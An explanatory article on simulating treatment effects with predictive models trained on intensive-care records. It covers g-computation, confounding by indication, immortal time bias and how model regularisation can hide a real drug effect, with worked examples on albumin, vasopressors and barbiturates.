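# Simulated treatment effects from predictive models in intensive care, and how model error undermines them

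## How does a predictive model simulate a treatment?

A what-if simulation estimates a treatment's effect from the records of past patients. Researchers train a model to predict an outcome, such as death, from each patient's condition and treatment. They then change the treatment in the model's input, hold the patient's history fixed, and compare the predictions. If a patient's predicted risk of death is 12% with the treatment variable off and 10% with it on, the simulated effect is a reduction of two percentage points.

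Researchers usually measure such an effect with a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Trials are slow, and in intensive care they often mean trying something invasive on very sick people. Stephanie Hu, who helped develop an early simulator, hoped for a quicker way to work out what is worth trying before anyone starts a trial that lasts years. Hu was speaking in *Deep-learning technique predicts clinical treatment outcomes*, a news article from IMES, a medical engineering institute at MIT.

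### What intensive-care records contain

Intensive care units (ICUs) treat patients whose organs are failing or might soon fail, and staff monitor them closely. The electronic record of a stay includes vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, laboratory values from blood samples, drug orders, ventilator settings if a machine is breathing for the patient, and the patient's death if it occurs. Each entry has a timestamp, and a single stay can produce thousands of entries.

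Two public databases supply much of the data for this research. One, MIMIC-IV, comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and covers 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). The team matched hospital files to state death records, so the database also includes deaths up to a year after a patient goes home. In an earlier release of 73,181 ICU stays, patients died in the hospital in 11.6% of stays and within a year in 38.6% (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Researchers can use data like these to study, for instance, whether adding the blood protein albumin to the fluids of patients with sepsis changes their risk of dying within 28 days, as in the worked example in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*.

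The other database, eICU, is broader and patchier. Philips, which sells a remote monitoring service to hospitals, gathered the data from 208 hospitals across the United States. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients in 2014 and 2015. In about 9% of those stays, the patient died in the hospital. Bedside monitors supply a median value for the main vital signs every five minutes. Heart rate is available for 96% of patients, but pressure inside the skull is available for fewer than 1%, because doctors monitor it only when they have a reason to.

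Hospitals collected these data for patient care and billing, which makes the treatment variable less accurate. The main drug table in eICU lists orders, which staff usually but don't always carry out, so a variable coded 1 for every order counts some patients as treated who never got the drug. A separate table covers continuous infusions, but it has no data from 56 of the 208 hospitals. For a patient at one of those hospitals, a zero may mean that the patient didn't get the drug or that nobody sent the data. MIMIC-IV is better because it also includes the hospital's electronic log of the drugs that staff gave.

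### Switching the treatment on and off

Suppose 10,000 ICU patients are at risk of some complication, and half of them, chosen at random for simplicity, get a drug that is supposed to prevent it. The complication occurs in 4% of patients without the drug and 2% of patients with it, so there are 200 cases among the 5,000 untreated patients and 100 among the 5,000 treated.

Statisticians describe the drug's effect with two potential outcomes for each patient. Y(1) is the outcome with the drug and Y(0) is the outcome without it, and each equals 1 if the complication occurs and 0 if it does not. The effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of the two outcomes can be observed. If a treated patient stays well, the record cannot show whether the drug prevented a complication or whether none was coming. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over the whole population.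 In the example it is −2 percentage points, because 200 of the 10,000 patients would have the complication if all of them got the drug and 400 would if none did.

An outcome model fills in the missing half with a prediction. Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2025), in *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference*, and Le Borgne, Chatton and colleagues (2021), in *G-computation and machine learning for estimating the causal effects of binary exposure*, both set out the procedure. Applied to the example, it goes like this:

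1. Fit a model f(x, a) to all 10,000 patients. It takes a patient's recorded characteristics x and a treatment variable a, which is 1 for the drug and 0 for no drug, and returns the risk of the complication.
2. Set a to 1 for every patient, whatever the patient really got, and predict.
3. Set a to 0 for every patient, leave x alone, and predict again.
4. Subtract the second prediction from the first.
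5. Average the 10,000 differences.

As a formula, with n patients:

estimated effect = (1/n) × Σ [ f(xᵢ, 1) − f(xᵢ, 0) ]

A 71-year-old patient with failing kidneys might have a predicted risk of 5.0% with the drug and 9.6% without it, a difference of −4.6 points. For a younger patient recovering from routine surgery, the two figures might be 0.5% and 1.1%. Each difference is an average for all patients with the same record, and two such patients can still respond differently. If the model has learned what the drug does, the average of the 10,000 differences comes out near −2 points. Reading that average as the drug's effect also requires some assumptions, chiefly that the record contains the reasons why some patients got the drug and others did not. In the example, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so no reasons related to the patient can be missing from the record, but in ordinary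 ICU care they can be.

Epidemiologists call this procedure g-computation and trace it to a 1986 paper by James Robins. In machine learning it is called the S-learner, where the S stands for "single", because one model covers treated and untreated patients together. The review of methods in *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) shows that the two names refer to the same procedure. The model handles treatment like any other predictor, as *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) points out. This matters because an ICU record can supply hundreds of other predictors. *Predicting Treatment Effects from Observational Studies Using Machine Learning Methods* (Smith and Chimedza, 2021) describes a variant with two models, one trained on the treated group and the other on the untreated group. Each model then predicts the missing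 outcomes for the other group.

### Writing an order into the record

The procedure so far yields one predicted outcome per patient for each treatment option. It leaves out the hours between treatment and outcome, when an intensive care patient's condition and treatment often change. For example, a sedative can lower a patient's blood pressure, leading a nurse to start a second drug to raise it, and that drug has effects of its own.

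A second form of what-if simulation generates the patient's course through these hours step by step. *G-Net* (Li, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network built to do this. The network predicts the patient's next measurements from the history so far, draws one set of values at random from that prediction, applies a treatment rule to them, and repeats the cycle until the end of the period. The rule can depend on the patient's condition. One example in the paper is to give half a litre of fluid whenever mean blood pressure is below 65, and none otherwise. The analyst runs the simulation many times from the same starting point to get a range of possible courses under that rule, then compares them with the courses under another rule. This is still g-computation, with simulated trajectories in place of a single prediction.

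Newer simulators use a generative event model, which researchers train to continue a patient's record event by event, much as a language model continues a text. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, trained one on the ICU records of a Massachusetts health system. They turn each stay into a sequence of codes for what happened, what the value was and how much time passed. From the record up to some moment, the model assigns a probability to every possible next code. The computer draws one, adds it to the record, and goes on until the simulated patient leaves the hospital, dies or reaches a limit on length. That makes one future. Lyu and colleagues sample 50, and the predicted risk of an event is a simple count:

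predicted risk = futures in which the event occurs ÷ futures that run long enough to settle the matter

To simulate a treatment, the simulation generates two sets of futures from the same patient history. In one set, it writes the drug order into the record after the delay typical of clinicians, and the model continues from there. In the other, it discards the drug whenever the model draws it and draws again. Both sets start from the same random numbers, so they are identical until the order. The simulated effect is the difference in predicted risk between the two sets, averaged over patients.

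This quantity differs slightly from the one the first form gives. After the order, the model also predicts the rest of the patient's care, which may include more doses, other drugs or none. The treated arm therefore estimates what would happen if the doctor ordered the treatment now and everyone then did what they usually do. This is close to simply switching the treatment on for a single infusion, but may not be for a drug that patients take daily for a week.

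Counting futures also adds noise. With 50 futures, one patient's estimated risk comes in steps of two percentage points. If the true risks are 4% and 2%, as in the running example, and the two sets of futures are independent draws, the standard error of one patient's difference is about 3.4 points, which is larger than the effect. Averaging over 10,000 patients reduces it to about 0.03 points. A few futures per patient can therefore be enough to detect a small average effect with a generative event model, provided the model has learned that effect.

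### Measuring how well a model predicts

Before they simulate anything, analysts usually check the model's predictions against what happened to patients whose records they kept out of training. Suppose they have 10,000 such patients with the same mix as in the example, 300 with the complication and 9,700 without it.

Sensitivity and specificity, two of the common measures, need a cut-off. The analyst picks a level of risk, say 10%, and the model flags everyone above it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the complication whom the model flags. If it flags 90 of the 300, sensitivity is 30%, and the other 210, whom it missed, are false negatives. Specificity is the share of patients without the complication whom the model does not flag. If it flags 485 of the 9,700 by mistake, specificity is 95%. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity.

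AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the complication above a random patient without it. A model with an AUROC of 0.80 ranks 80% of such pairs correctly, while random guessing would score 0.50. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, doubling every patient's predicted risk would leave it unchanged, even if it made the model badly wrong about how many patients develop the complication.

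That mistake shows up when we check calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 5%, about 50 should have the complication. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the mean squared difference between each patient's predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the complication occurs, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the complication occurs and 0.01 if it does not. When a complication is rare, even an uninformative forecast gets a low score. If 3% of 10,000 patients have the complication, forecasting 3% for every patient gives a score of 0.029.

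Lyu and colleagues' model is an example of what good models achieve on real ICU data. On average across 19 prediction tasks, most of them about events within the next day, it reached an AUROC of 0.84 and a Brier score of 0.089, and its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about three percentage points.

All five measures compare a prediction with what happened under the treatment the patient got. The simulated effect depends just as much on the prediction for the treatment the patient did not get, and real records contain no outcome to compare that with. For this reason, Li and colleagues also tested G-Net on artificial patients from a mathematical model of the heart and blood vessels, where they could compute both outcomes.

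### A difference of 0.1 points

Suppose an analyst fits an outcome model to the 10,000 patients and uses it to predict each patient's risk with and without the drug. The average predicted risk is 2.95% with the drug and 3.05% without it, so the simulated effect is a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. A hospital using that estimate would conclude that it had to treat 1,000 patients to prevent one complication, when the true number is 50, and might reasonably stop buying the drug.

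The mistake is obvious in the example only because the example specifies the drug's true effect. An analyst with real records has only the 0.1, and can't tell from it whether the drug does nothing or the drug halves the risk and the model failed to learn this.

Le Borgne and colleagues studied whether barbiturates, which ICU doctors sometimes give in the first day of dangerously high pressure in the skull, affect how well patients recover. They had 252 patients, 74 of whom got the drugs, and ran the same procedure with several outcome models. With a model the investigators specified by hand, barbiturates reduced the share of patients with a good recovery at three months by an estimated 17.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 28.4). The estimated reduction was 6.2 points with a weighted blend of machine-learning models and 0.4 points with a neural network, whose interval included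 zero. Someone who tried only one model could therefore have concluded that barbiturates do a good deal of harm or that they make no difference, depending on the model. Doctors still disagree about whether these drugs help, so there was no accepted answer to check the three estimates against.

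## When is the difference between two predictions a treatment effect?

The barbiturate estimates differed because the models differed, but a better model does not remove every source of error. Let m(x, a) be the true expected outcome among patients with record x who got treatment a. If the outcome is death, m(x, a) is the share of those patients who die. An outcome model f estimates m from a limited number of patients. A what-if simulation can be wrong because f is far from m. It can also be wrong because the difference m(x, 1) − m(x, 0) is not the treatment's effect, and then even a model that matched m exactly would give the wrong answer. Whether the difference equals the effect depends on how doctors chose whom to treat, and if it doesn't, more data of the same kind does not help.

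### The g-formula

The g-formula gives the conditions under which m is enough:

average treatment effect = mean over all patients of [ m(x, 1) − m(x, 0) ]

Interpreting the difference between two predictions as a treatment effect requires three assumptions, which *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) sets out formally. We can see where each one enters by starting with the average outcome if everyone got the treatment, E[Y(1)], where E stands for the average.

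1. Group the patients by record. E[Y(1)] is the average, over all the records in the population, of E[Y(1) | x], the average outcome under treatment for patients with record x. This is arithmetic and assumes nothing.
2. Look only at the treated patients in each group, and assume that E[Y(1) | x] = E[Y(1) | x, treated]. This holds if the treated and untreated patients with the same record would have done equally well, on average, had all of them got the treatment. That is the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. The step also needs some treated patients with record x, which is the assumption of overlap.
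3. Replace the potential outcome with the recorded one, so that E[Y(1) | x, treated] = E[Y | x, treated] = m(x, 1). This holds if the treatment is well defined, meaning that what the treated patients got is the treatment in the question.
4. Do the same for no treatment to get m(x, 0), subtract, and average over the patients.

An invented example shows why the grouping matters. Of 10,000 ICU patients, 4,000 have falling blood pressure. Doctors give a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, to half of these patients and a third of the others. The drug cuts everyone's risk of death by a fifth, from 40% to 32% in patients with falling pressure and from 10% to 8% in the others.

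| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling pressure | 2,000 | 640 (32%) | 2,000 | 800 (40%) |
| Stable pressure | 2,000 | 160 (8%) | 4,000 | 400 (10%) |
| All patients | 4,000 | 800 (20%) | 6,000 | 1,200 (20%) |

The g-formula averages the difference in the risk of death with and without the drug over both kinds of patient. The difference is −8 percentage points for 4,000 patients and −2 points for the other 6,000, so the average is −4.4 points, or 440 fewer deaths if everyone got the drug than if no one did. A direct comparison of treated and untreated patients shows no difference, since one in five dies in each group.

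Suppose the record leaves out blood pressure. Then m is 20% with the drug and 20% without it, and a model that learned m perfectly would simulate an effect of zero. This is confounding by indication, because falling pressure is both a reason to give the drug and a cause of death. The bias can easily be larger than the benefit. If doctors gave the drug to three quarters of the patients with falling pressure and a tenth of the others, 28% of treated patients would die, against 15% of untreated ones. The model would then simulate an increase in deaths from a drug that reduces them.

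### How intensive care strains the assumptions

Real vasopressors raise the same problem. In *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies to see whether patients do better if doctors start a vasopressor before they finish giving fluids. In septic shock, the body's response to an infection makes blood pressure collapse, and the sickest patients tend to get the drug soonest. Among the cohort studies, which compare patients as doctors happened to treat them, four linked an early start to fewer deaths, one linked it to more deaths, and three found no association. The two randomised trials found no difference in their main outcomes, even though fluid volumes in the first day differed by 1.1 to 2.1 litres between the groups.

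An analyst can adjust for severity only as far as the record captures it. A doctor may start a vasopressor because a patient looks grey and clammy, and the database may have no column for that. As Gutman and colleagues point out, no test on the data can show that such factors are absent, and adding more patients does not remove the bias they cause. The analyst can ask what the doctor knew when making the decision, since a factor that had no influence on the decision cannot confound the estimated effect. A sensitivity analysis can estimate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn the result.

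Overlap fails when doctors have no real choice. If a patient's blood pressure stays dangerously low after several litres of fluid, almost any doctor will start a vasopressor, so the data contain hardly any similar patients who didn't get one. The model still returns a value for m(x, 0), but it has to extrapolate from healthier patients. Adding more variables to the record makes it more likely to contain all the confounders, but can make overlap worse. The added variables split the patients into finer groups, and some of those groups will contain only treated or only untreated patients. *Causal thinking for decision making on EHR* (Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a trade-off between the two assumptions.

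In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies*, Simha, Ortholand and colleagues (2026) used the g-formula to simulate rules for discharging patients from the ICU, with data from 82,480 admissions in MIMIC-IV. One rule keeps patients in the ICU until their breathing, circulation, consciousness and blood chemistry all meet set thresholds. No discharge in the data matched that rule, yet the simulation gave a 90-day mortality of 86.0% (95% confidence interval 83.4% to 89.4%). The real figure for these patients was 20.1%. The models had seemed sound beforehand because they gave a mortality of 19.1% for the discharge decisions that doctors actually made. The first overlap check had also shown no problem, because it pooled the decisions to discharge with the far more common decisions to keep a patient.

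The narrow interval covers chance variation, but not the error from extrapolating to kinds of patients the data don't include. An estimate of 86% is absurd enough that anyone would check it. If a model extrapolates in the same way but the estimated difference is near zero, nobody has a reason to check the result.

The third assumption, a well-defined treatment, can fail in practice. In the vasopressor studies, an "early" start could mean anything from 25 minutes to three hours after the patient's arrival, the diagnosis of shock or the first fluids. Hamadtalla and colleagues decided against pooling the results because the studies had not tested the same treatment. An outcome model with a single on/off variable for vasopressors combines different versions of the treatment, so its simulated effect is an average over whatever drugs, doses and start times the hospital used.

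"No treatment" needs a definition too. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk of renal replacement therapy* compared patients who got vasopressin, a second vasopressor, within six hours with patients who did not but could get it later. Its neutral result is a reason not to start vasopressin early as routine kidney protection, but it is not evidence that the drug is useless for patients who need it later.

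### Measurements from after the decision

Adding variables measured after the treatment can also distort the simulated effect. A vasopressor works by raising blood pressure. If the record x includes the patient's blood pressure an hour after the treatment decision, switching the drug on while holding x fixed compares treated and untreated patients who ended up with the same pressure. This removes the benefit the drug provides by raising blood pressure. If the drug saves lives only in that way, the simulated effect is zero. The drug can even look harmful, because a patient who needed it to reach a normal pressure was probably sicker than one who got there without it.

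Epidemiologists call a variable like this a mediator because the treatment affects it and it affects the outcome. The usual advice is to adjust only for what was recorded before the treatment decision. This takes care in the ICU, where analysts often summarise a patient's first hours or first day in a single number. The vasopressin study had adjusted for measurements from the same six hours in which patients could get the drug. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the measurements from the start of that period, the estimates were similar.

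Measurements taken after a treatment decision can make a model look better in testing than it is when the decision has to be made. Doutreligne and colleagues trained a model to predict death within 28 days in patients with sepsis, using measurements from the first 24 hours in the ICU. Its AUROC on new patients was 0.80. This fell to 0.75 when they gave it only what doctors knew before starting fluids, which is all they have when deciding about fluids. A model trained on the earlier measurements reached 0.79 with the same information. Choosing by the ordinary test score would have selected the model that predicts worse at the time of the decision.

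Even an accurate risk prediction is not enough to decide whom to treat. One patient may have a 60% risk of dying that no drug can change, while another has a 10% risk that a drug would halve. The second patient is the one to treat. The decision depends on the difference between the outcomes with and without treatment, and a model can predict the observed outcome well and still get that difference wrong. For instance, a vasopressor order helps a model predict death because it marks a patient as very sick, but when an analyst switches the order on in that model, the simulated patient gets worse. Some of the models that Lyu and colleagues compared with their simulator did reverse the direction of drug effects. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* makes the related point that a strong predictor can be less useful than a moderate one that doctors can change.

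### Surviving long enough to get the treatment

Suppose a drug does nothing, and doctors plan to give it to 500 of 1,000 patients after 24 hours in the ICU. In each half, 50 patients die on the first day and 50 die later. The 50 patients who were due to get the drug but die on the first day never receive it, so the record lists them as untreated. The treated group then has 450 patients and 50 deaths, a mortality of 11%. The untreated group has 550 patients and 150 deaths, a mortality of 27%, so the drug appears to cut mortality by more than half.

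A comparison has immortal time bias if patients had to survive for some period, such as the first 24 hours, to be counted as treated. Deaths in that period can then occur only in the untreated group. Intensive care is especially prone to this bias because so many deaths come early. A what-if simulation inherits it if the treatment variable means "got the drug at some point during the stay", because the model learns that treated patients tend to have survived the first day.

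The bias can be large in real studies. *Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection* (Yates, Parks and Dodd, 2025) discusses a study of ICU patients with severe influenza, some of whom got the antiviral drug oseltamivir. In a simple comparison, the treated patients died at about half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.95). When the researchers counted each patient as untreated until the first dose, the hazard ratio rose to 0.87 (0.48 to 1.61), which was no longer evidence of a benefit.

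Sometimes patients must survive for a certain time to count as treated. In one analysis of a blood-filtering treatment for sepsis, patients counted as treated only after two sessions 24 hours apart, and none of them died before day 3. *Suspected bias in selection criteria of target subpopulation and its validation* argues that the reported survival benefit may come partly from this rule.

Immortal time usually makes a treatment look better than it is, while confounding by indication often makes it look worse, and the two can cancel. Yates and colleagues suspect that this happened in a study of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. Treated and untreated patients were ventilated or died at almost the same rate (hazard ratio 1.04). But by their calculation, immortal time alone should have made an ineffective drug appear to halve that rate. Sicker patients probably got the drug more often, which pushed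 the estimate back up. Randomised trials later found that hydroxychloroquine does not help, so the estimate was about right, apparently by luck. The same two biases could also hide the effect of a drug that works.

### Delay before intensive care

Real records can show several of these problems at once. *Indication bias*, a tutorial on Gaël Varoquaux's website, asks whether getting hospital patients to the ICU faster would reduce their risk of sepsis. It uses the records of 34,253 patients, 4.3% of whom had sepsis. The simplest analysis picks a cut-off and compares patients who reached the ICU sooner with those who took longer:

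| Cut-off | Sepsis if faster | Sepsis if slower | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 5.7% | 3.4% | +2.2 |
| 12 hours | 4.3% | 4.3% | 0.0 |
| 24 hours | 4.1% | 4.6% | −0.6 |

Speed seems to be harmful, irrelevant or helpful depending on the cut-off. An analyst who happened to choose 12 hours would have reported no effect, and the large number of patients would have made that result look reliable.

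The reason is that the risk is high after both the shortest and the longest waits. About 6% of the patients who went to the ICU almost at once had sepsis, compared with about 2% of those who waited around five hours and almost 7% of those who waited longest. It is much easier to believe that doctors rush patients to the ICU because they are already very ill than that going straight there causes sepsis, which would have to be true if delay itself explained this pattern. Patients who spend days on a ward may include those whose decline was hard to spot.

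The tutorial then fits outcome models that include age, sex and seven vital signs and blood results, and predicts each patient's risk at a range of delays. With logistic regression, which here can only fit a smooth curve that moves in one direction, the predicted risk rises slowly with delay, and the high risk of patients who went straight to the ICU disappears. A more flexible model, built from many small decision trees, preserves that high risk. In this model, the adjustment explains part of the risk after long delays but almost none of the risk in immediate admissions.

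A different method estimates each patient's probability of reaching the ICU within three hours, then gives more weight to patients whose actual speed was unusual for their condition, which makes the fast and slow groups more alike. This reduces the difference at the three-hour cut-off only from 2.2 to 1.8 points. The two groups have broadly similar estimated probabilities, so lack of overlap is not the main problem. More likely, the recorded measurements contain only some of the reasons why doctors send a patient to the ICU. If some of those measurements were taken after the patient arrived there, adjusting for them may also remove part of any effect of the delay. The 1.8-point difference is therefore not evidence that hospitals should slow down ICU admission.

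### Albumin in sepsis

Target trial emulation can avoid at least the design errors. The analyst describes the randomised trial that would answer the question, then copies it as closely as the records allow. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* uses this method to study albumin in patients with sepsis, who need intravenous fluids to restore blood flow to their organs. Salt solutions, known as crystalloids, are cheap and safe, but much of the fluid leaks out of the blood vessels. In theory, albumin should keep more of the fluid in the vessels.

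| Part of the trial | In the albumin study |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults in the ICU with sepsis and at least 24 hours of follow-up |
| Treatment | Albumin and crystalloids within the first 24 hours |
| Comparison | Crystalloids only in the first 24 hours |
| Outcome | Death within 28 days |
| Start of follow-up | First crystalloids |

The researchers found 18,121 such patients in MIMIC-IV, of whom 3,559 got albumin. (The groups in their table add up to 18,421.) The albumin patients were sicker in most respects. 80% were on vasopressors, compared with 42% of the others, and they had higher organ failure scores, though only 31% were emergency admissions, compared with 57% of the others. Using a diagram of what doctors know about causes and effects in sepsis, the researchers adjusted for 24 variables. Some confounders were not in the database, so the researchers used severity scores and similar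 variables as proxies.

The researchers then changed one part of the analysis at a time. Patients who got albumin received it on average 6.7 hours after their first crystalloids, which leaves a little immortal time. When the analysis allowed albumin to start up to 72 hours into the stay, the estimate changed direction and albumin seemed to save lives. Dropping antibiotics from the confounders made almost no difference, but dropping all the clinical measurements produced a sizeable bias. Adjusting only for variables such as age, sex and insurance gave almost the same result as not adjusting at all.

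The choice of model could also change the conclusion. With random forests, which average many decision trees and can represent curved relationships, almost every method pointed to no effect. Several methods suggested that albumin reduced mortality when they used linear models, including the doubly robust methods, which combine an outcome model with a model of who gets treated. Some estimates lay outside each other's confidence intervals, so, as with barbiturates, a single model's interval understated the uncertainty.

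For albumin, though, the random-forest estimates could be compared with randomised trials, and they agree. The pooled trial results show no clear average benefit, with an odds ratio of 0.93 for death within 28 days (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.08). The random-forest analysis was also able to produce an effect, since its estimate moved away from zero when the researchers allowed more immortal time or dropped important confounders. They modelled outcomes separately in the two groups, which avoids a problem Gutman and colleagues warn about, where a single outcome model returns zero because it ignores the treatment variable. All this makes the albumin result much more credible than a difference of zero from one untested model.

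The agreement is partly circular, however, because Doutreligne and colleagues preferred the random forests in part for matching the trials. Without the trials, an analyst might reasonably have trusted a linear model and reported that albumin saves lives. The trials also found no average benefit, so matching them is better evidence that an analysis doesn't produce false effects than that it would detect a modest one. The trials do not rule out a modest benefit, since their interval extends to a 20% reduction in the odds of death.

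An average near zero can also hide a benefit for some patients. In a subgroup analysis of one trial, albumin reduced deaths among patients with septic shock (relative risk 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.99) but not among the others (1.13, 0.92 to 1.39). The MIMIC-IV analysis also found a benefit in septic shock when the researchers used a linear model to compare subgroups. When they used a random forest instead, all the subgroup estimates fell on the same side of zero, which is inconsistent with an average effect of zero.

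## Why can a model show no effect when the treatment works?

Even if all the g-formula's assumptions hold, the fitted model f can give a difference near zero when the true m does not.

### Two errors and one difference

Let e₁ be the model's average error when it predicts the patients' risk with the treatment, and e₀ its average error when it predicts their risk without it. Since f is m plus an error, the g-formula gives

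simulated effect = true effect + (e₁ − e₀)

In the running example, the drug lowers the risk of a complication from 4% to 2%, but the model predicted 3.05% without the drug and 2.95% with it. Its errors were −0.95 and +0.95 percentage points, a difference of 1.9, so the simulated effect was −2 + 1.9 = −0.1 points. Each prediction was off by less than a point, and the model correctly predicted the total of 300 complications among the 10,000 patients.

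Other combinations give the same −0.1 (all figures are in percentage points):

| | True effect | Error with drug | Error without drug | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless drug, accurate model | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Useful drug, model almost ignores it | −2.0 | +0.95 | −0.95 | −0.1 |
| Useful drug, model wrong only about treated patients | −2.0 | +1.9 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Harmful drug | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

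The analyst sees only the last column. Large errors do no harm if they are equal, so a model that put every risk five points too high would still give the right effect. (All this concerns predicted probabilities. Yes-or-no predictions can hide an effect in a further way, if the model misses most of the events.)

In the example, the analyst could find both errors because a coin toss decided who got the drug. The model predicts a 2.95% risk for the treated patients, but 2% of them have the complication. In ordinary ICU data, treated and untreated patients differ, so the analyst can't use the model's error on the treated patients to find its error when simulating treatment for the untreated.

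*How to Select Predictive Models for Causal Inference?* (Doutreligne and Varoquaux, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated treatment that prevents deaths among patients with many chronic illnesses and does little for healthier ones. Few of the sickest patients go untreated. A random forest predicts the observed outcomes better than a straight-line model but estimates the effect worse, because its errors in the sickest patients differ between the treated and the untreated. The straight-line model has the wrong shape but extrapolates better to the few untreated patients among the sickest.

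They also use an inequality that limits how wrong the effect can be:

(e₁ − e₀)² ≤ 2 × (e₁² + e₀²)

The two sides are equal when the errors have the same size and opposite signs. A model that ignores a treatment makes such errors when half the patients get it, because it predicts a risk halfway between the true risks with and without treatment. Ignoring the treatment therefore causes the largest error in the estimated effect that is possible for a given amount of prediction error.

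### How little the drug affects the training score

Training adjusts a model to improve a score, such as the mean squared error of its predictions. A treatment can matter a great deal to patients and barely affect that score. Let p(x) be the share of patients with record x who get the treatment. Doutreligne and Varoquaux split the outcome into three parts, a step known as the Robinson decomposition:

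outcome = prediction from x alone + (a − p(x)) × effect(x) + noise

A model that leaves out the treatment loses the middle part, and its mean squared error rises by the average square of that part:

cost of ignoring the treatment = mean over all patients of [ p(x) × (1 − p(x)) × effect(x)² ]

In the example, p(x) is one half for everyone and the effect is 0.02, so ignoring the drug adds 0.25 × 0.02² = 0.0001 to the model's mean squared error. That is about 0.3% of the outcome's total variance, which is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. A model that gives everyone a risk of 3% has a Brier score of 0.0291, compared with 0.0290 for one that gives each group its true risk. If only a tenth of the patients had received the drug, it would account for about 0.1% of the variance. Many models are trained on log loss instead, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but the drug still accounts for only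 about 1.3% of that loss.

The example has enough data for a simple comparison of the treated and untreated groups to detect the difference, which is almost six standard errors from zero. During training, however, the model can also use hundreds of other variables, most of which predict the complication better than the drug does.

Chance can also reverse such a small gain. Analysts often choose between versions of a model by their scores on patients kept out of training. In about one in six sets of 1,000 such patients, the model that gives everyone a risk of 3% would score better than the one that gives each patient's true risk.

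Hahn, Murray and Carvalho (2017) explain in *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* that many models can fit the same data almost equally well but imply quite different treatment effects, especially if the effect is modest and the outcome depends mostly on the patient's other characteristics. The estimated effect then depends heavily on which kinds of model the method favours.

### Shrinking the drug's coefficient

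With hundreds of variables, a model can fit patterns that arose by chance, so most methods favour simple models. Analysts add a penalty for complexity, which is called regularisation. The lasso, a common version for linear models, penalises the total size of the coefficients. *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference* (2026) explains that the lasso shrinks coefficients towards zero and sets some of them to exactly zero.

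Suppose the variables are uncorrelated and the analyst has scaled each one to a standard deviation of 1. The lasso then moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount. One standard deviation of the drug variable is half the switch from 0 to 1, so a treatment effect of −2 percentage points becomes a coefficient of −1 point. An organ failure score might have a coefficient of 3 points. If the penalty shrinks both coefficients by 0.95 points, the score's coefficient falls to 2.05 and the drug's becomes −0.05, so switching the drug on changes the predicted risk by −0.1 points. If the penalty shrinks them by 1 point or more, the simulated effect is exactly zero.

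Decision trees can also leave out the drug. A tree divides the patients step by step, each time using the variable and cut-off that reduce the squared error most, and predicts the average outcome in each final group. Dividing the example's patients by drug reduces the error by 0.0001. Suppose a tenth of them have failing kidneys and a 12% risk, compared with 2% for the rest. Dividing by kidney failure reduces the error by 0.0009, so the tree does that first. The groups shrink with each division, and in a small group a blood test with many possible cut-offs will often reduce the error more than the drug does, just by chance. If none of the divisions that place a patient in a final group use the drug, the prediction is the same with or without it. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. If one tree in twenty gets the drug's effect right and the others don't use the drug, the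 forest's simulated effect is −2 ÷ 20 = −0.1 points.

The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) says many machine-learning methods are likely to shrink a small treatment effect to zero when one model covers both groups. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* reports an example from a randomised trial, so confounding cannot explain it. Canvassers had ten-minute conversations with voters in Miami to reduce prejudice against transgender people. Among the 501 people analysed, the conversations raised tolerance by 0.22 on a scale where scores ran from −2.3 to 2, about three standard errors above zero. A single random forest fitted to both groups gave a much lower average effect, and almost none of its estimates for individuals differed significantly from zero. The researchers then grew 100,000 trees on the same data and found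 that they very rarely split on the treatment.

This is partly because, by the formula above, the conversations account for only about 1% of the variance in tolerance, while a linear model of people's characteristics and earlier attitudes explained 77% of it in the comparison group. But a small share does not always lead to a false null. In a second trial, of 229,461 voters, a letter threatening to tell people's neighbours whether they had voted raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points. By the same formula, the letter accounts for about 0.4% of the variance in turnout. This trial had only seven other variables and far more people, and the single forest gave almost the same estimates as two forests fitted to the two groups separately (correlation 0.99).

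Shrinkage helps when a treatment does nothing. In simulations of this case, the single model did very well because it often left the treatment out. But it can also leave out a treatment with a modest effect and so estimate that effect as zero. *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2017) points out that two separate models can err in the opposite direction, because shrinking each model's coefficients separately can push the difference between them away from zero even if the treatment does nothing.

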